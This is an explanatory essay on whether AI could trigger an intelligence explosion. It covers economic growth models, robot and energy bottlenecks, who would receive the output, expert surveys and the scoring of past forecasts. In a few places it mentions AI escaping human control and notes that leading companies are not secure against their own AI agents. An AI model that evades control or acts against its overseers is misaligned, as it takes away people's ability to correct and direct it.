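Even a thousandfold increase within a few years requires either a very short doubling time at the start or very fast learning. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But flies and rats find their food ready-made, while an industrial economy has to mine, refine and transport its materials. When Davidson and Hadshar extend the learning trends as far as Earth's energy supply allows, they get a final doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend. The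 last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust such trends that far.

### What the growth models imply

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out when automation would make growth explosive. If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and buildings and A is the level of technology. If people invest a fifth of output and 5% of the stock wears out each year, then with A at 0.4 the stock grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If A doubles, the stock grows by 11% a year. Growth keeps speeding up as technology improves, but output never becomes infinite.

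If machines also do all the research, the equations can produce a finite-time singularity, provided that earlier discoveries make later ones easier. Partial automation can be enough too. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. If 1% better technology directly raises output by 1%, the feedback is

1/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ)

and growth is explosive when this is above 1. The first part is how much better technology adds to the stock of machines, and the second is how much more machines add to technology. φ (phi) is higher when past discoveries make new ones easier to find. With half of all tasks automated and φ at 0.5, the feedback is 2. With φ at −2, a value based on studies of how ideas get harder to find, it is only a third, and machines would have to do more than three quarters of all tasks.

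In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with loops in software and hardware research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that if AI automated every sector equally, automating 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in goods production. But near the threshold, growth could take many decades to become explosive.

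These low thresholds depend on the assumption that enough output from automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of the others, which Aghion and colleagues also assume for partial automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that tasks are more like links in a chain, so the ones AI can't do would hold back the whole economy, as they do in AI research.

Historical data support the less optimistic assumption. Under the more optimistic one, the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings should equal the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but the owners' share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, which they call a "heroic measurement",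 and because people may have kept finding new tasks for themselves.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. The table applies their formula to three shares of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. A higher elasticity means tasks can make up for one another more easily.

| Share of the economy automated | Output with an elasticity of 0.3 | With 0.5 | With 0.75 |
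|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times today's | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A third (all mental work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The formula doesn't account for displaced workers moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If 5% of workers now do those tasks and everyone else joined them, the tasks would have 20 times as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.3, output could then reach about 72 times today's level instead of 3.6 times. Binder similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. Human bottlenecks would therefore matter most while a large share of the work was still beyond AI. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI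 has removed the vast majority of these bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this process. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines for every task improve as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but reply that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is consistent with this. The main disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks, many of which are physical. The slower simulation doesn't resolve this, because its pace of automation is based on the past, when there was no superintelligence.

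### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots that can replace people in most physical jobs don't exist yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, which is close to that trend. But these robots are doing very little to build other robots. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, and Denain and Rivière note that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

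Companies are only starting to use humanoid robots in industry. GXO and Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk says customers could receive the first ones in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Factories also use many robotic arms, but production of these takes about eight years to double.

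Household work is a good test because every home is different. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they hadn't been in before. Without Figure's data on human behaviour, the success rate was 9%. That is rapid progress, but a robot with a 56% success rate would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 300 attempts. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* similarly reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid's whole body but is still far from tidying a room as easily as a person does.

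AI could close this gap quickly. Binder argues that the machinery is already good enough, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and that robots lack a mind to control them. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would solve the hardest part of robotics, and the remaining delay would come from building the robots.

### The slowest step

Denain and Rivière estimate how long that might take if demand for robots suddenly soared. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car factory can switch to a new product in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are the precision gears in a robot's joints. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none go to other uses. Robots also need chips, which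 are already in short supply.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots, each doing the work of three people by running day and night, would add less than 1% to the world's labour force. However, the production estimate assumes that ordinary managers run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. A superintelligence with capable robots should be able to increase production faster.

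Electricity generation could grow more slowly still. Binder finds that in an all-out expansion, it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If each later doubling took one to two years, a tenfold increase would take seven to nine years. He expects that everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. At first, physical goods would get more expensive, because investors would compete with consumers for materials and machinery.

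People would also have to consume less at first to have more later. They now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double every 20 months if they consumed only half and invested the rest. Consumption would initially fall by more than a third and take about 14 months to recover.

Post-scarcity within months of superintelligence is very unlikely, because even one new factory takes about half a year to build and the economy would need several rounds of building. Only machines that copy themselves without ordinary factories could bring abundance that quickly, and none exist outside biology. Abundance within about ten years is physically plausible if AI can do all kinds of physical work, and better technology could shorten this to a few years.

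Governments and local residents could delay it for much longer. Communities already block data centres, and they might object more strongly to mines, power stations and automated factories doubling in number every year. Binder replies that a country that refused would soon fall far behind one that agreed, so "someone would say yes." This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but a delay of a few years in most countries would not be unusual.

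### What would stay scarce

Machines can build taller buildings and make remote places more pleasant, but they can't create more land in the centre of Paris. If most manufactured goods became nearly free, people would have more money to compete for such places, which could push up prices there.

There would probably be enough energy to increase output tenfold, but not a thousandfold at today's efficiency. The world uses about 20 trillion watts. Solar panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity could supply ten times that from about 4% of the world's land. Even if they covered all the land, they would supply less than 300 times current use.

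Nuclear power needs far less land, but all the energy it produces eventually becomes heat. At a thousand times today's energy use, that heat would amount to about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a sixth of what the planet absorbs from the sun, and would raise temperatures by around 10°C or more. Solar panels mostly avoid this by using sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. A thousandfold rise in output would therefore require either much more efficient machines or industry in space.

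Raw materials seem less of a problem. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. He estimates that if countries replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, output would double closer to every two years than every year.

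Human attention can't grow in the same way. An AI companion could listen to someone all day, but the average person can't receive more attention from other people than the average person gives. Status is scarce by definition, because only one person in a hundred can be in the top 1%. More production wouldn't change this, though competing in more fields could give people more chances to stand out.

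People may also want some services from other people even when machines could do them better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet audiences still watch people play. People may likewise still want human teachers, carers, musicians and athletes.

Such services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a table costs as much as ten music lessons today. If robots made tables a hundred times cheaper and music teachers earned as much as before, one lesson would cost as much as ten tables. If their incomes held up, people could still afford at least as many lessons as before, but lessons would take up more of their spending.

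The growth forecasts differ so much partly because Binder counts physical output, such as steel, machines and houses, while Jones and Tonetti measure GDP, which depends on prices. If houses became ten times as plentiful and almost free, their contribution to GDP would grow by much less than tenfold. GDP could therefore grow fairly slowly while people became far richer in material goods.

### Who would get the output

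People can still be in need even when the world produces enough for everyone. Farmers already grow enough food for the whole population, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry because they can't afford it or because war keeps it from reaching them.

Most people get their income from work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and cut the share of income that goes to workers. Wages could rise or fall. In the United States, workers now receive about two thirds of all income. If output rose tenfold and their share fell to 10%, they would earn 50% more in total than they do now. If their share fell to 5%, they would earn 25% less.

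Closing the gap would be affordable, because in an economy ten times as large as today's, a tenth of output would equal everything produced now. A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money, or give every citizen part-ownership. But that depends on the government wanting to do it and on the machines being in its country. A poor country whose exports depend on cheap labour could lose its main source of income without owning any of the robots that replaced its workers.

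Binder worries that automation would also weaken people's power to demand a share. Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, which has given citizens some influence. A government with robot factories and robot weapons would not need them for either, much as rulers who live off oil can ignore their people. A country that started two doublings ahead of its rival would also have four times the industrial output, and could use it to build weapons instead of houses.

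Oil wealth hasn't always had this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when it began exporting oil in the 1990s, and most of its people stayed poor while the ruling family grew rich.

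## What experts expect and how past forecasts fared

The later steps of the scenario haven't happened yet, so much of the argument about them rests on expert judgement. AI researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, and those at AI companies tend to take it more seriously than those at universities. Past forecasters have usually predicted what AI would be able to do better than how the world would respond.

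### What AI researchers say

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven of them worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

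Twenty of the 25 experts named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research, then runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven cited limits on computing power, and 15 distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

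Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden event.

The two groups also work in different cultures. Company researchers said that their leaders encourage them to discuss self-improving AI, and that they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Sceptics replied that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to please investors. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which could explain much of the gap between the groups' views even if working at a company changed nobody's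 mind.

The numbers don't show what share of all AI researchers hold these views, and Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus. They invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They looked for people who had published on the subject, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group of machine-learning researchers on a similar question. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. It then asked how likely the argument for this loop was to be "broadly correct".

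| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Researchers' opinions barely changed in seven years, even though language models improved enormously. Both surveys came before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

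One expectation from the 2025 interviews has already partly come true. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten thought companies would reserve AI that could speed up research for their own use, mostly because of competition and scarce chips. Only four expected a public release. Anthropic and OpenAI are now keeping their strongest models internal, but the staff who want to withhold these models are worried about safety.

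### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues published their paper on September 28, 2026. Its more than 20 authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

One paper argues that AI is on course to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It argues that this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that governments should prepare now because they would have too little time once it began. The paper warns that people could lose control of AI, and that an intelligence explosion would weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. A country might turn a small lead in military research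 into a decisive one, and a leader who could automate the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

They are much less sure that an explosion will happen. They call the evidence preliminary and say it is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent one. They have no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold it back. They suggest that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, based on what they call tentative extrapolations. They add that AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time.

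News coverage left out some of this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the authors as saying that self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, but added later in the article that they think this is far from certain.

They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, having outsiders test new models before companies use them internally, and drawing up emergency plans. A government could reasonably do all this even if it thought an explosion unlikely, because the recommendations depend more on how much is at stake than on how likely an explosion is.

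Several authors work for companies with a stake in the subject. Pachocki and Clark help run companies that are trying to automate AI research, Eric Horvitz works for Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek is partly at Anthropic. The paper lists Dawn Song only under her university, but Stan cites a report that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic report that the paper takes its figure on AI-written code from.

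AI companies can profit when investors believe that their products will soon improve themselves. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. But the authors are asking for audits and possible limits on these companies, and many of them, including Hinton and Bengio, list no commercial AI company as an employer. The conflicts of interest are a good reason to check the companies' figures independently.

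### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They count both as "normal" technologies, even though both transformed the world. They objected to treating AI like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

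Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will change the economy slowly even if its abilities improve fast. In May 2026, they repeated their reasons in a newsletter that is also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Somebody has to turn each new ability into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation. They cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs because economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment has risen even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate.

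Narayanan and Kapoor's position now includes an important exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception leaves more room for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, though *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had earlier explained why one is hard to find.

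In September 2026, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, Narayanan listed the steps between handing a task to AI and an intelligence explosion. Delegating a task isn't the same as automating it, and automating every task doesn't automate the whole process. Even an automated process might not speed up progress, and faster progress might not be self-reinforcing.

He also thinks making researchers more productive may not speed up science. Individual scientists have been producing more, yet by most measures science as a whole has slowed. People aim for output because it is easy to see, while real progress often becomes clear only in hindsight. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

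Ordinary growth and employment figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI has spread so far, but they are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion because its economic effects could appear late. The exception also means that their framework doesn't predict whether one will happen. Narayanan's separate argument about human bottlenecks does predict this, and companies could test that argument by measuring whether research speeds up proportionally as AI takes over more tasks.

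The two camps disagree less about policy than about forecasts. Narayanan wants people to stay involved at enough points to keep control, and thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. But he and Kapoor are wary of restricting AI to prevent harms that haven't happened yet. They would rather help society withstand misuse of AI than try to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands.

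### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Because he claimed only better-than-even odds, one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. It does show that someone can describe a feedback loop correctly and still predict its arrival decades too early.

Vinge gave a wider range, expecting the Singularity between 2005 and 2030 (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In late 2026, AI surpasses people at many tasks but not at almost all of them. Vinge was therefore right that the Singularity wouldn't come before 2005, but it would have to come within the next four years to fall within his range.

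Kurzweil attached dates to many of his predictions, with mixed results. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by speaking to a computer. Computers later became very good at recognising speech, but most people still type. His two most famous dates are 2029 for AI that matches human intelligence and 2045 for the Singularity. Some forecasters now expect AI to match human intelligence before 2029, a date that once seemed far too early.

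### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives numbers and dates in a detailed story. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain fully automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says this timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030.

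The table combines Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of 2025 with an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project and later news. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI models fix real software bugs.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion | Right |
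| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 | A few months early |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months ahead | Wrong |
| The best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months | Right |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |
| A $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026 | Anthropic sought $1.4 trillion in November | Too early |
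| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, if METR is right | Close |
| Coding fully automated in early 2027, superintelligence by the end of the year | Not yet due | Can't be scored |

The authors think their forecast of public attention to AI was their largest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but they suspect the survey was a bad measure, since AI does seem more prominent than before. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff by mid-2026. They doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI meets that standard, because neither is secure against its own AI agents.

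The scenario's pace also implies that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. It may never be clear whether this prediction came true, because METR has too few tasks of that length to check.

In August, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate of the pace from about 65% of the scenario's speed to between 70% and 90%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the group left some old predictions out of the second, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping an early miss may account for part of the improvement. The group is also assessing its own forecasts, though it publishes the details.

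Their forecasts have changed a great deal since the scenario came out. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that three of the authors moved their dates later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more conservative forecast, before two of them moved back. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as one reason, and Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

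The forecast dates moved again after METR's November report on Anthropic. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows every author now expecting AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. These authors have sensibly moved their forecasts both earlier and later as the evidence changed. But the exact year is too uncertain to plan around when a forecast can move by a year and a half in three months.

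### Abilities and effects

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the coding at AI companies, and it was wrong about the speed by less than a factor of two. Revenue was an exception, growing slightly faster than predicted. The predictions about how governments and the public would react were less accurate.

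The predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have fared similarly. The essay predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews its main predictions and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was about the industry rather than AI's abilities. Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to fall behind, and they didn't.

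AI's abilities are probably easier to predict than its effects because they have followed fairly steady trends in computing power and algorithms, which companies partly control. Effects also depend on what customers, voters and governments decide to do. This pattern is tentative because there are few detailed forecasts to compare, and people remember a forecaster's hits and misses more readily than the many predictions nobody checked.

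Slow adoption elsewhere may do little to slow change inside an AI company, because the company uses its own models. Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic while most executives elsewhere still saw no effect on productivity. Past forecasting errors are therefore a better reason to doubt early dates for cheap goods and longer lives than for automated AI research.
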